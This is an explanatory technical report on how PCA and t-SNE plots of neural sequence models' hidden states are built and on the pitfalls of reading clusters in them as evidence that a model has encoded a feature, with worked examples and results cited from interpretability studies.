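# Using t-SNE and PCA plots of hidden states to check what a neural sequence model has encoded

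## Hidden states, input features and what a plot is asked to show

Researchers plot hidden states to find out what a neural sequence model has learned about its input. A sequence model processes an ordered series of elements, such as the words of a sentence or successive readings from a sensor. At each step it computes a hidden state, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. People cannot interpret that many numbers by eye, so researchers reduce the vectors to two dimensions. They mostly use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, or t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which places points so that near neighbours stay near. They then colour each point in the scatterplot by some property of the input, such as the language of a sentence. If the colours form separate groups, they conclude that the model has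 encoded that property.

The practice became common with the neural translation models of 2014 and is still routine. Whether a plot supports a conclusion about what the model has encoded depends first on where the plotted vectors come from.

### How a sequence model produces hidden states

Recurrent neural networks are the older design. They take in one element at a time and update a single vector after each. If $x_t$ is the element at step $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state after it, the update is

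$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on everything before it, $h_t$ can carry information about the whole series so far. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare the hidden state to a memory. The simplest version of $f$ is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$. It multiplies the old state and the new element by separate learned matrices, adds the results and applies tanh to each entry, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

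Ming and colleagues found that reading a hidden state one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single input word changes almost every entry and a single entry may respond to many different words. This is why researchers are interested in methods that treat the vector as a whole.

Many recurrent models are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a variant that retains information for longer. An LSTM keeps two vectors at every step, a cell state and a hidden state, and engineers often stack several layers, each with its own pair. In *LSTMVis*, a tool for browsing these vectors, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found the cell states easier to work with but called both kinds "hidden states" for simplicity. Readers of a plot of "hidden states" should therefore check which of the two it shows.

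Translation poses a further problem because the output rarely has the same length as the input. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) solved it by joining two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the whole source phrase, and its last hidden state, a vector of 1,000 numbers, serves as a summary $c$ of the phrase. The decoder then generates the translation one word at a time. Each of its states depends on its previous state, the previous output word and the summary: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, c)$. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) instead uses the summary only once, as the decoder's starting state. Its LSTMs had four layers of 1,000 cells, and each layer has a hidden state and a cell state, so the summary of a sentence contains 8,000 numbers.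 In both designs, the decoder receives information about the source only through the summary, which makes the summary the obvious thing to plot.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which have no running state of this kind. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers, and in each layer a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. This produces a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, write each one as $h_i^{(l)}(x)$, the hidden state for input $x$ at token $i$ and layer $l$, where layer 0 is the embedding, the vector a token has before any context reaches it. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the state after layer $l$ is the token's embedding plus the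 outputs of all the blocks up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). One of the models Sadeghi and Becker study, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers. Counting layer 0, a sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 33 × 20 = 660 vectors, each with several thousand entries, while a plain one-layer recurrent network would produce 20 vectors.

### From hidden states to a table

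PCA and t-SNE both start from a table with one row per vector and one column per entry. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, build theirs in the standard way from short descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", in several languages. For every layer, they average the vectors of each description's tokens and stack these averages into a matrix with $N$ rows, one per description, and $d$ columns, one per dimension of the hidden state. Each row would become one point in a plot.

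A row can also be an average of hidden states from many runs. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) uses an LSTM with a 64-number state to predict the stress in a metal plate from the history of its deformation. The paper averages the state at each time step over all 3,000 test simulations and plots one point per step, so about a hundred points represent the whole test set. This plot can show how the average state changes during a run, but not whether runs differ from each other, because averaging removes those differences before the projection.

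The choice of which vectors go into the table matters more than its usual place in a figure caption suggests. An encoder's last state depends only on the input, but a decoder state also depends on the words already written, so groups among decoder states may reflect the output. In a language model that only continues text, the corresponding choice is between the tokens of the prompt and the tokens the model generates. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model image captions and measured how well the arrangement of its hidden states matched an image model's arrangement of the corresponding pictures. With the same model and captions, states from the prompt scored 0.184 and states from the generated text scored 0.410, where 1 would be a perfect match.

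The choice of layer can reverse what a plot appears to show. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave two language models the same reasoning questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi and recorded the hidden state at the last position in every layer. The states for the same question in different languages grew more similar towards the middle layers and less similar again near the output. The states for different questions in the same language did the opposite. They report that their PCA and t-SNE plots agree with these similarities. When points are coloured by language, a late layer therefore suggests that the model separates its inputs by language, while a middle layer suggests that language makes little difference. A paper that shows only one of these layers gives an incomplete picture.

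Many researchers use the HuggingFace library to extract hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that for two common model families, the library returns the raw vector for every layer except the last, where it returns a normalised vector. This normalisation may account for part of any difference between the plots of the last two layers.

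The remaining choice is which position in the sequence to use, such as the last state or an average over all of them. The last token's state can draw on everything before it, which is a reason to use it alone. But *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports better results from averaging when the feature is the language of the text, and attributes this to the last token's sensitivity to position and closing punctuation. Sadeghi and Becker tried max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, and the last token worked better for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked better on texts about the environment, and max pooling worked better on texts about social matters and corporate governance. Ribeiro and colleagues searched 576 configurations for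 a signal of whether a program is correct, and the best position changed from one benchmark to the next. These studies all measured how well a feature can be detected or steered, not how a plot looks. Still, a plot starts from the same vectors, and there seems to be no default that is safe for every feature.

For recurrent encoders, the last state is the natural choice, but one still has to know which input the encoder read last. Sutskever and colleagues fed source sentences in backwards because this improved translation, so their encoder's final state follows the first word of the sentence.

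### Where the colours come from

An input feature is a property of the input that one can determine without the model, such as its language, its word order, or the type of movement a sensor recorded. Whether a program passes its tests is also an input feature, even though one has to run the program to find out. The label "unknown" in one of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments is not an input feature, because they derive it from the model's answers to each question. Groups that match such a label are evidence about the model's behaviour, and it would be a mistake to describe them as something the model picked up from the text.

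Neither PCA nor t-SNE takes labels as input. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), who introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, note that in their figures a point's class determines its colour or symbol but not its coordinates. This is the technique's real strength. When the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows a trained network's vectors for photographs of cats and of cars in two separate clumps, t-SNE cannot have used the labels to separate them, because it worked only from the vectors and the distances between them.

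The labels can influence the rest of the study. A researcher who samples only a hundred English sentences and a hundred Hindi ones has built two groups into the data before any model runs. The researcher also knows the labels while choosing among layers, positions and projections. With 33 layers, three ways of pooling and two projections, one model and one set of inputs yield 198 candidate plots, and the researcher is likely to publish one of the clearer ones.

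This report also refers often to linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to identify a feature from hidden states. An intervention changes a hidden state, for example by adding a vector to it, to test whether the model's output changes as predicted.

### The argument, premise by premise

Papers tend to draw a conclusion from a plot in a single sentence. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) trains a small image network to tell handwritten fours from nines. A t-SNE plot of the network's hidden layer has two clusters, and the paper says this "confirms that the model learned a powerful internal representation for classification". The study of the metal plate is more careful. It matches four clusters in its PCA plot to the four segments of the loading path, and adds that its results do not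 establish what mixture of physical quantities the hidden state holds.

Written out for a feature F, the argument starts from an observation, that the plot shows groups and the groups match the values of F. It then needs four premises:

1. The groups exist in the full hidden space, the space of the original vectors before any projection.
2. The model learned them.
3. They follow F and not some correlate of F.
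4. The model uses F to produce its output.

The conclusion is that the model has encoded F. How many of the premises it needs depends on what "encoded" means, and authors rarely define the word. If it means only that F is recoverable from the hidden states, the conclusion doesn't need the claim about use, and arguably doesn't need the claim about learning. Most readers will take the word to mean more than that.

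Each premise can fail on its own. A bookshop can serve as an analogy. A new assistant has shelved the stock across two floors. The owner maps the books on one sheet of paper, drawing one dot per book and keeping neighbouring books next to each other. She then colours the dots by genre. The crime novels form a separate red cluster, so she concludes that the assistant has learned to sort by genre and finds books that way.

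She may be wrong about the shop itself. Perhaps crime blends into thrillers and thrillers into horror along one unbroken shelf, and the drawing introduced the white gaps around the red clump. In that case, the assistant did sort by genre, but the shelf has no separate groups.

A plot of hidden states can show groups that come from the input rather than from training. English and Hindi sentences, for example, share few tokens, so they may well land in different regions of the hidden space before the model is trained.

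Clusters in a plot of hidden states may match a label only because the label correlates with another property. Suppose a bookshop assistant sorts the shelves by size. If the crime novels are small paperbacks and the cookery books are large, colouring the books by genre makes them look sorted by genre. To tell the difference, the owner would have to find some oversized crime novels and see where they went. In a set of sentences, length or topic might have the same effect as size.

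Finally, the assistant may have sorted the books by genre on purpose but make no use of the order. When a customer asks for a crime novel, he looks up the title in a catalogue that lists a shelf number for each book. If the owner moved the crime section upstairs overnight and updated the catalogue, the assistant would serve customers exactly as before. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read information from a hidden state even though it has no effect on the model's output. Even for features that do affect the output, the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one that best changes the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found such a difference in 59 of 60 cases across layers, models and two concepts.

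The sketch can also hide a distinction that the assistant does make. It shows both floors on one sheet, so if crime is directly above romance, the red and pink dots mix, and the owner will wrongly conclude that the assistant cannot tell the two genres apart.

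## PCA and the features it can hide

A PCA plot shows hidden states along the directions in which they vary most. This makes the plot easy to reason about, but it can hide features encoded mainly in other directions. Points that are far apart in the full space can therefore land on the same spot in the plot.

### How PCA builds the plot

PCA first subtracts the mean hidden vector from each hidden vector. This moves the mean to the origin and leaves all distances between points unchanged. We call the table of centred vectors $X$ and its $N$ rows $x_1, \dots, x_N$.

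The next step looks for the direction in which the rows vary most. For a vector $v$ of length 1, the product $x_i \cdot v$ is the position of point $i$ along $v$, and the variance of these positions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i\cdot v)^2=\frac{1}{N}\lVert Xv\rVert^2.$$

The singular value decomposition, $X = USV^\top$, gives the unit vector $v$ that makes $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ as large as possible. The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $S$ contains the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. If $v$ has coordinates $a_1, a_2, \dots$ along these directions, then $\lVert Xv\rVert^2 = \sum_j a_j^2\sigma_j^2$. The $a_j^2$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $\sigma_j^2$. It is largest when all the weight is on $\sigma_1^2$, so the best direction is $v_1$. Among the directions perpendicular to $v_1$, the best is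 $v_2$.

The plot puts hidden vector $i$ at $z_i = (x_i\cdot v_1,\; x_i\cdot v_2)$. The explained variance of the plot is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts how many PCA directions it takes to explain 95% of the variance in a transformer's activations.

PCA retains as much of the variance as any linear map to two dimensions can, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of projection methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find dates from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. PCA has no settings to tune, and the same data always gives the same plot, apart from possible mirror images. But a different sample of inputs can change the directions it projects onto.

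### What a linear projection guarantees

Each centred vector consists of a part inside the plotted plane, which is $z_i$, and a remainder $r_i$ perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the distance between two vectors in the full hidden space satisfies

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2.$$

The directions PCA drops can only add to the distance between two points, so points are never farther apart in the plot than in the full hidden space. If every red point in the plot is at least 4 units from every blue point, the same is true in the full space. If a straight line separates the colours in the plot, a flat boundary separates them in the full space too.

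The gap between red and blue may still be small compared with the spread that the plot omits. If two red points that look close together are 50 units apart in the full space, a gap of 4 units does not make red and blue two compact groups.

An overlap in the plot is no evidence that the groups overlap in the full space, because $r_i$ and $r_j$ can differ by any amount while $z_i$ and $z_j$ coincide. Explained variance limits this difference only on average, because it equals the share of the average squared distance between points that the plot retains. Even when explained variance is high, the plot can entirely miss a small but perfectly consistent difference between the groups.

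### A feature that the plot leaves out

Suppose the hidden vectors of a set of sentences vary in three perpendicular directions. Position along the first depends on sentence length and has variance 25. Position along the second depends on topic and has variance 9. Along the third, every past-tense sentence is at +1 and every present-tense sentence is at −1. Tense is unrelated to length and topic. Half the sentences are in each tense, so the variance along the third direction is 1.

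| Direction | What varies | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | length | 25 | 71.4% |
| 2 | topic | 9 | 25.7% |
| 3 | tense | 1 | 2.9% |

The two axes of the PCA plot are length and topic. Together they explain 34/35 of the variance, or about 97%, which most readers would take to mean the plot is faithful. The tenses are thoroughly mixed when the points are coloured by tense. Yet a threshold at zero on the third direction separates the sentences by tense without error, and a linear probe would easily find that direction.

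With these sentences, tense would appear in the plot only if its variance exceeded 9, which would require values beyond +3 and −3. If the sentences all had the same length, the first direction would have no variance, tense would become the second component, and the plot would show two clean bands, even though the model and its encoding of tense had not changed. Whether a feature appears in a PCA plot therefore depends on how much it varies relative to everything else that varies in the chosen inputs.

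This also happens in real networks. In 1991, Elman applied PCA to a recurrent network with 70 hidden units that predicted the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The second component distinguished singular from plural subjects. The type of verb (whether it requires, allows or excludes an object) appeared in the plane of components 1 and 3. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs, and the nesting of relative clauses appeared in components 1 and 11. The standard scatterplot of the first two components would have missed the separation between nouns and verbs, which is basic to the grammar.

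Elman found these components by looking through many components. This is a reasonable remedy, but seventy components make 2,415 possible scatterplots, and some may match a label by chance. Elman also chose test sentences with similar words so that grammatical differences would stand out, which is the same as lowering the nuisance variance in the example above.

### Six phrases per panel

The best-known PCA plot of a sequence model comes from Sutskever and colleagues, whose encoder represents a sentence with 8,000 numbers. They ran phrases through the trained translation model and projected the resulting states to two dimensions. The figure has two panels with six hand-picked phrases each.

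The left panel shows phrases in which Mary admires, respects or is in love with John, and the same phrases with the names swapped. In the right panel, either "she" gives "me" a card in the garden or "I" give "her" one, and each meaning has three wordings: a plain active sentence, an active sentence that starts with "In the garden", and a passive sentence. In both panels the phrases cluster by meaning. Sutskever and colleagues conclude that the representations are sensitive to word order and "fairly insensitive" to a change from active to passive voice. They do not report the explained variance or say whether they plotted all 8,000 numbers or only part of the state.

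The plot supports the claim about word order better than the claim about voice. "Mary admires John" and "John admires Mary" contain the same words, so a model that ignored order would give them identical states. The plot shows a gap between them, and a gap in a PCA plot also exists in the full hidden space, so this model clearly does not ignore order. The claim about voice relies on active and passive sentences being close together in the plot, but they may be far apart in the directions that the plot omits, just as the two tenses were in the example.

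The right panel contains a good test of whether the state encodes more than the pronouns. The passive "I was given a card by her" has the same pronouns as "I gave her a card" but the opposite meaning, and it is grouped with the sentences in which she is the giver. If the state encoded only the pronouns, the sentence would be in the other group. But the whole figure has only two passive sentences. A probe for voice, trained on many sentences, would be a much better test of whether the state encodes voice.

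The small number of phrases also affects what explained variance can mean. After centring, the rows of the table add up to zero, so each row is determined by the others, and $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Six phrases therefore span at most five, however many numbers the state contains. The two largest of five variances must account for at least two fifths of their total:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_5^2}\;\ge\;\frac{2}{5}.$$

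If Sutskever and colleagues fitted PCA to each panel separately, which is the natural reading, both six-phrase plots retain at least 40% of the variance whatever the model learned. Six unrelated random vectors in 8,000 dimensions would score close to that minimum, because they are all nearly the same distance apart. For 1,000 phrases the minimum would be 2/999, or 0.2%, so an explained variance of 45% would be striking, although it would be unremarkable for six.

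Separation by chance is also more likely with few points. There are ten ways to split six points into two groups of three. If no three points are in line, a straight line can produce three to six of these splits, depending on the arrangement. So even if the positions had nothing to do with meaning, a line would separate the two meanings 30% to 60% of the time. The phrases form clusters in both panels, which is better evidence than a dividing line in one. Still, twelve hand-picked phrases are only an illustration and don't show how the encoder treats sentences in general.

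### Noun phrases and verb phrases

Strobelt and colleagues used far more data. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 650 hidden units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations. When they selected a noun phrase in LSTMVis, the tool returned phrases with similar states, and almost all of them were also noun phrases. To check this outside the tool, they took all the multi-word phrases in an annotated part of the collection and ran PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into different parts of the plot, although the training task didn't use either category.

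For each phrase, Strobelt and colleagues recorded which units were above a chosen threshold during the phrase, then ran PCA on these on/off patterns rather than on the raw hidden states. The separation in the plot reflects a real difference between the patterns, and since the patterns are computed from the hidden states, the states must differ too. But thresholding is not linear, so a straight boundary between the patterns does not imply a straight boundary between the raw states.

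Thresholding helps PCA because an entry that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so no single unit can dominate the components. This may partly explain why the plot worked, since Strobelt and colleagues found that projections of the raw values on large datasets "did little to reveal interpretable patterns".

### Extreme vectors in language models

The tanh in a simple recurrent network limits the length of a hidden vector, but a transformer has no such limit because its layers keep adding to the vector. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) measured the length of hidden states in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B on passages from old books. In the middle layers of both models, the vector at the first token was far longer than all the others. LLaMa's input normally begins with a special start token, but most words in its vocabulary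 also produced a very long vector when Ning and colleagues put them first.

The extra length comes from a few coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical values and barely change between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the long vector points in almost the same direction for texts from different tasks and stays that way through the later layers. The vector therefore carries very little information about the text.

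A few such vectors are enough to take over PCA. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the rows sit together at distance $L$ from the mean of the ordinary rows, and the ordinary rows have total variance $s^2$. The direction towards the extreme rows then holds at least this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{pL^2}{pL^2+s^2}.$$

If one token in 128 is extreme and $L$ is 100 times $s$, the share is 98.7%. The first axis of the plot then separates first tokens from all the others, which shrink to a narrow strip. Colouring those other tokens by language or topic would show no pattern along that axis, even if the model separated the languages or topics perfectly.

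Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related bound for the table of a single text without centring. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. Then

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

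Choosing $v$ along the first token's vector gives $\lVert Xv\rVert^2 = M+\alpha R$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over all directions. The first direction's share of the total is therefore at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$, which approaches 1 as $M$ grows relative to $R$.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B. They removed what the first layer's feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately, adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the concentration in one direction did not develop.

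#### How much of the variance is at stake

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on encyclopaedia text at the middle layer of several models. The table shows the share of variance along the first component for all tokens, without the first token, and without either the first token or special tokens such as start markers.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
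|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Pythia and Qwen. Even in Llama, the fix depends on the set-up. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the usual start token, the first component still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position. Filtering by vector length seems more dependable. In Qwen3-8B, they removed every vector longer than five times the median, which took out 0.8% of the vectors at an early layer and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

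Contrary to the usual reading of explained variance, the GPT-2 plot that retains more variance is the less informative one. The plot with all tokens retains over 96% of the variance but mostly shows which token came first. Without the first token, the first component holds 3.9% and the second cannot hold more, so the plot retains less than 8%. Because this plot omits over 92% of the variation among ordinary tokens, an overlap in it is very weak evidence of an overlap in the hidden states.

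Delisle and Tan give a real example similar to the tense one. They tried to predict a token's frequency from the GPT-2 hidden state and scored the predictions by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Predictions from the first component alone scored 0.000, while predictions from the hidden state with that component removed scored 0.938. Almost all the information about token frequency is therefore in the few per cent of variance outside the first component. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that variance is similarly concentrated after one early GPT-2 block, where 2 of 768 dimensions account for 90% of it, and argues that variance is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

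The first principal component's share of the variance varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% at the embedding, 93% at layer 3 and 64% at the last layer. It falls to 6% after the final normalisation, which the HuggingFace library includes in the last layer it returns for some models. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed at about 5% or less at every layer.

Not every study finds such extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and in models like Llama-3-8B, explaining at least half of the variance took hundreds of components. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found very long first-token vectors in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. The two studies most likely differ because they put different tokens into their tables. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026)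 reports a milder case, in which the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average across models and the top five held about 19%. Coordinates with that much variance can shift the directions of the leading components without dominating them.

#### What appears after the correction

Ning and colleagues used two remedies. They left out the first token in most plots, and in some they rescaled every vector to length 1. After rescaling, no two vectors can be more than 2 apart, so a rare extreme vector has little influence. Rescaling also helped when they plotted several layers together, because later layers have longer vectors and would otherwise have dominated the plot. But rescaling removes any information in the vectors' lengths, and the guarantee about gaps then applies to the rescaled vectors.

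They also skipped the centring step to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PCA finds the directions in which the vectors' squared coordinates, measured from the origin, are largest on average. If the average vector is long, the first axis may point mostly towards it and show little of how the vectors differ. The explained variance of such a plot is therefore not comparable with that of an ordinary PCA plot.

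With the first token removed, the plots showed the states moving steadily from layer to layer, and in GPT-2 they also traced curves that followed a token's position in the text. To look beyond the first two components, Ning and colleagues computed six and plotted all 15 pairs.

Their most prominent finding is that, across the middle layers of both models, the vectors that attention adds to the hidden state occupied one region of the PCA plot and those that the MLPs add occupied another, with or without rescaling. However, each plotted point is an average over many texts (128 for GPT-2). If the texts vary independently, averaging over 128 of them shrinks the spread about elevenfold, which can turn two overlapping clouds into separate ones. The individual vectors might therefore overlap even though their averages don't. Ning and colleagues also plotted 500,000 individual vectors with UMAP,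 a nonlinear method related to t-SNE, and the two kinds of output again occupied distinct regions. This avoids the averaging problem, but UMAP can stretch distances, so a gap in its plot doesn't guarantee a gap between the original vectors, as a gap in a PCA plot does.

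## t-SNE step by step

t-SNE, like UMAP, arranges points by their neighbours and does not project them onto directions of the hidden space. It first converts the distances between hidden vectors into affinities, which measure how strongly two vectors count as neighbours. It then puts one point per vector in the plane and moves the points until the affinities in the plot resemble those in the hidden space. Points that end up side by side were usually neighbours in the full hidden space. Most other things a viewer might read from the plot, such as the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters, are much less reliable.

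### Affinities and perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton centre a Gaussian bell curve on each hidden vector $x_i$ and use it to weight all the other vectors. The affinity of $x_j$ to $x_i$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The denominator makes the affinities around $x_i$ add up to 1, so $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking $x_j$ as the neighbour of $x_i$. The width $\sigma_i$ of the bell curve differs from vector to vector.

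Suppose $x_i$ has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2=1$. The weights are $e^{-1}=0.368$ and $e^{-4}=0.018$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.386, gives affinities of 0.953 and 0.047. The second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, but its affinity is about a twentieth as large.

The user does not choose the widths directly. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each vector this perplexity:

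$$\text{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If the affinities were spread evenly over $k$ neighbours, the perplexity would be $k$, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example it is 1.21 because nearly all the weight is on one neighbour. Widening the curve to $2\sigma_i^2=3$ changes the affinities to 0.731 and 0.269 and raises the perplexity to 1.79. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a perplexity of 40 in their experiments and called values between 5 and 50 typical.

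Because the width adapts, only relative distances matter. If a vector in a sparser region has neighbours ten times as far away, at squared distances 100 and 400, the search for the same perplexity of 1.21 gives $2\sigma_i^2=100$, and the affinities are again 0.953 and 0.047.

Adding a constant to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged. With squared distances of 101 and 104, the common factor $e^{-100}$ cancels and the affinities are still 0.953 and 0.047, although the second neighbour is now only 1.5% farther away than the first. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove several theorems about misleading plots.

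Because t-SNE focuses on neighbours, it can also show a feature that PCA hides. In the earlier example, tense accounted for 2.9% of the variance and was invisible next to length and topic. Suppose there are 1,000 such sentences, with length and topic normally distributed. Near the middle of the cloud, a sentence has about 30 neighbours of its own tense within 1.3 units, while every sentence of the other tense is at least 2 units away. At perplexity 30, well under 1% of its affinity goes to the other tense, so t-SNE tends to keep the tenses apart. With only 100 sentences, too few of the same tense are that close, so the affinities spread over both tenses.

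### Making the affinities symmetric

The affinity of $x_j$ to $x_i$ usually differs from that of $x_i$ to $x_j$. For a table of $n$ vectors, t-SNE averages the two and divides by $n$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

All the $p_{ij}$ together then add up to 1. Three points on a line show what the averaging does. Put A at 0, B at 1 and C at −2, and set the perplexity to 1.21, so that each point gives 0.953 to its nearer neighbour and 0.047 to the other. A is the nearer neighbour of both B and C, and B is the nearer neighbour of A. The results are

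$$p_{AB}=0.318,\qquad p_{AC}=0.167,\qquad p_{BC}=0.016.$$

C hardly counts as a neighbour of A, with an affinity of only 0.047. But A is the main neighbour of C, which raises their joint affinity to about half that of A and B. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this averaged form to handle outliers. With a single width for the whole table, an outlier would have almost no affinity to anything, and its position in the plot would be nearly arbitrary. Averaging makes the affinities of every point add up to more than $1/2n$, so an isolated hidden state still gets pulled towards some other points, however far away they are.

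### Crowding and the heavy tail

t-SNE also computes affinities between the points in the plot. An earlier method, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), used a Gaussian for these too, and the points tended to bunch together in the middle of its plots. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

This happens because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If hidden vectors fill the ball evenly, then for every vector within half the radius of the centre there are 1,023 farther out. In a plane, doubling the radius only multiplies the area by 4, so fitting 1,024 times as many points at the same density takes a disc with 32 times the radius. Points that were at most twice the inner radius from the centre must therefore spread out to as much as 32 times that radius. A plane also can't preserve every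 distance exactly, because eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane.

With a Gaussian in the plot, SNE treats those far-off positions as errors. Each moderately distant pair attracts slightly, and the many slight attractions add up and close the gaps between clusters. t-SNE replaces the Gaussian with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly. If $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ in the plot, the affinities there are

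$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The table lists the distance between two points at which each curve falls to a given height, before the division by the sum.

| Height of the curve | Distance, Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ | Distance, Student-t $1/(1+d^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 31.6 |

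For close pairs, the Gaussian and Student-t curves give similar distances. At a height of 0.01, the Student-t distance is more than four times the Gaussian distance. Moderately distant points can therefore be placed farther apart without penalty, which leaves room between clusters.

The white space in a t-SNE plot thus comes partly from the choice of curve. *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* varies the degrees of freedom of the t-distribution used for this curve. Very large values reproduce SNE, while values below 1 give heavier tails and reveal smaller clusters than the standard plot shows. The number of clusters a viewer counts therefore depends partly on this setting, which most users leave at 1.

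### Moving the points

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This cost penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing distant vectors close together. If two hidden vectors are close neighbours, with $p_{ij}=0.1$, and the plot puts them far apart, with $q_{ij}=0.001$, their term is 0.46. If they are distant, with $p_{ij}=0.001$, and the plot puts them close together, with $q_{ij}=0.1$, the term is about −0.005. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a large value for one pair leaves less for the others.

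The algorithm lowers the cost by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every point a small step in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. The gradient for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j \frac{p_{ij}-q_{ij}}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

Each pair of points acts like a spring. If $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the points are too far apart in the plot and attract each other. If $p_{ij}$ is smaller, they repel each other.

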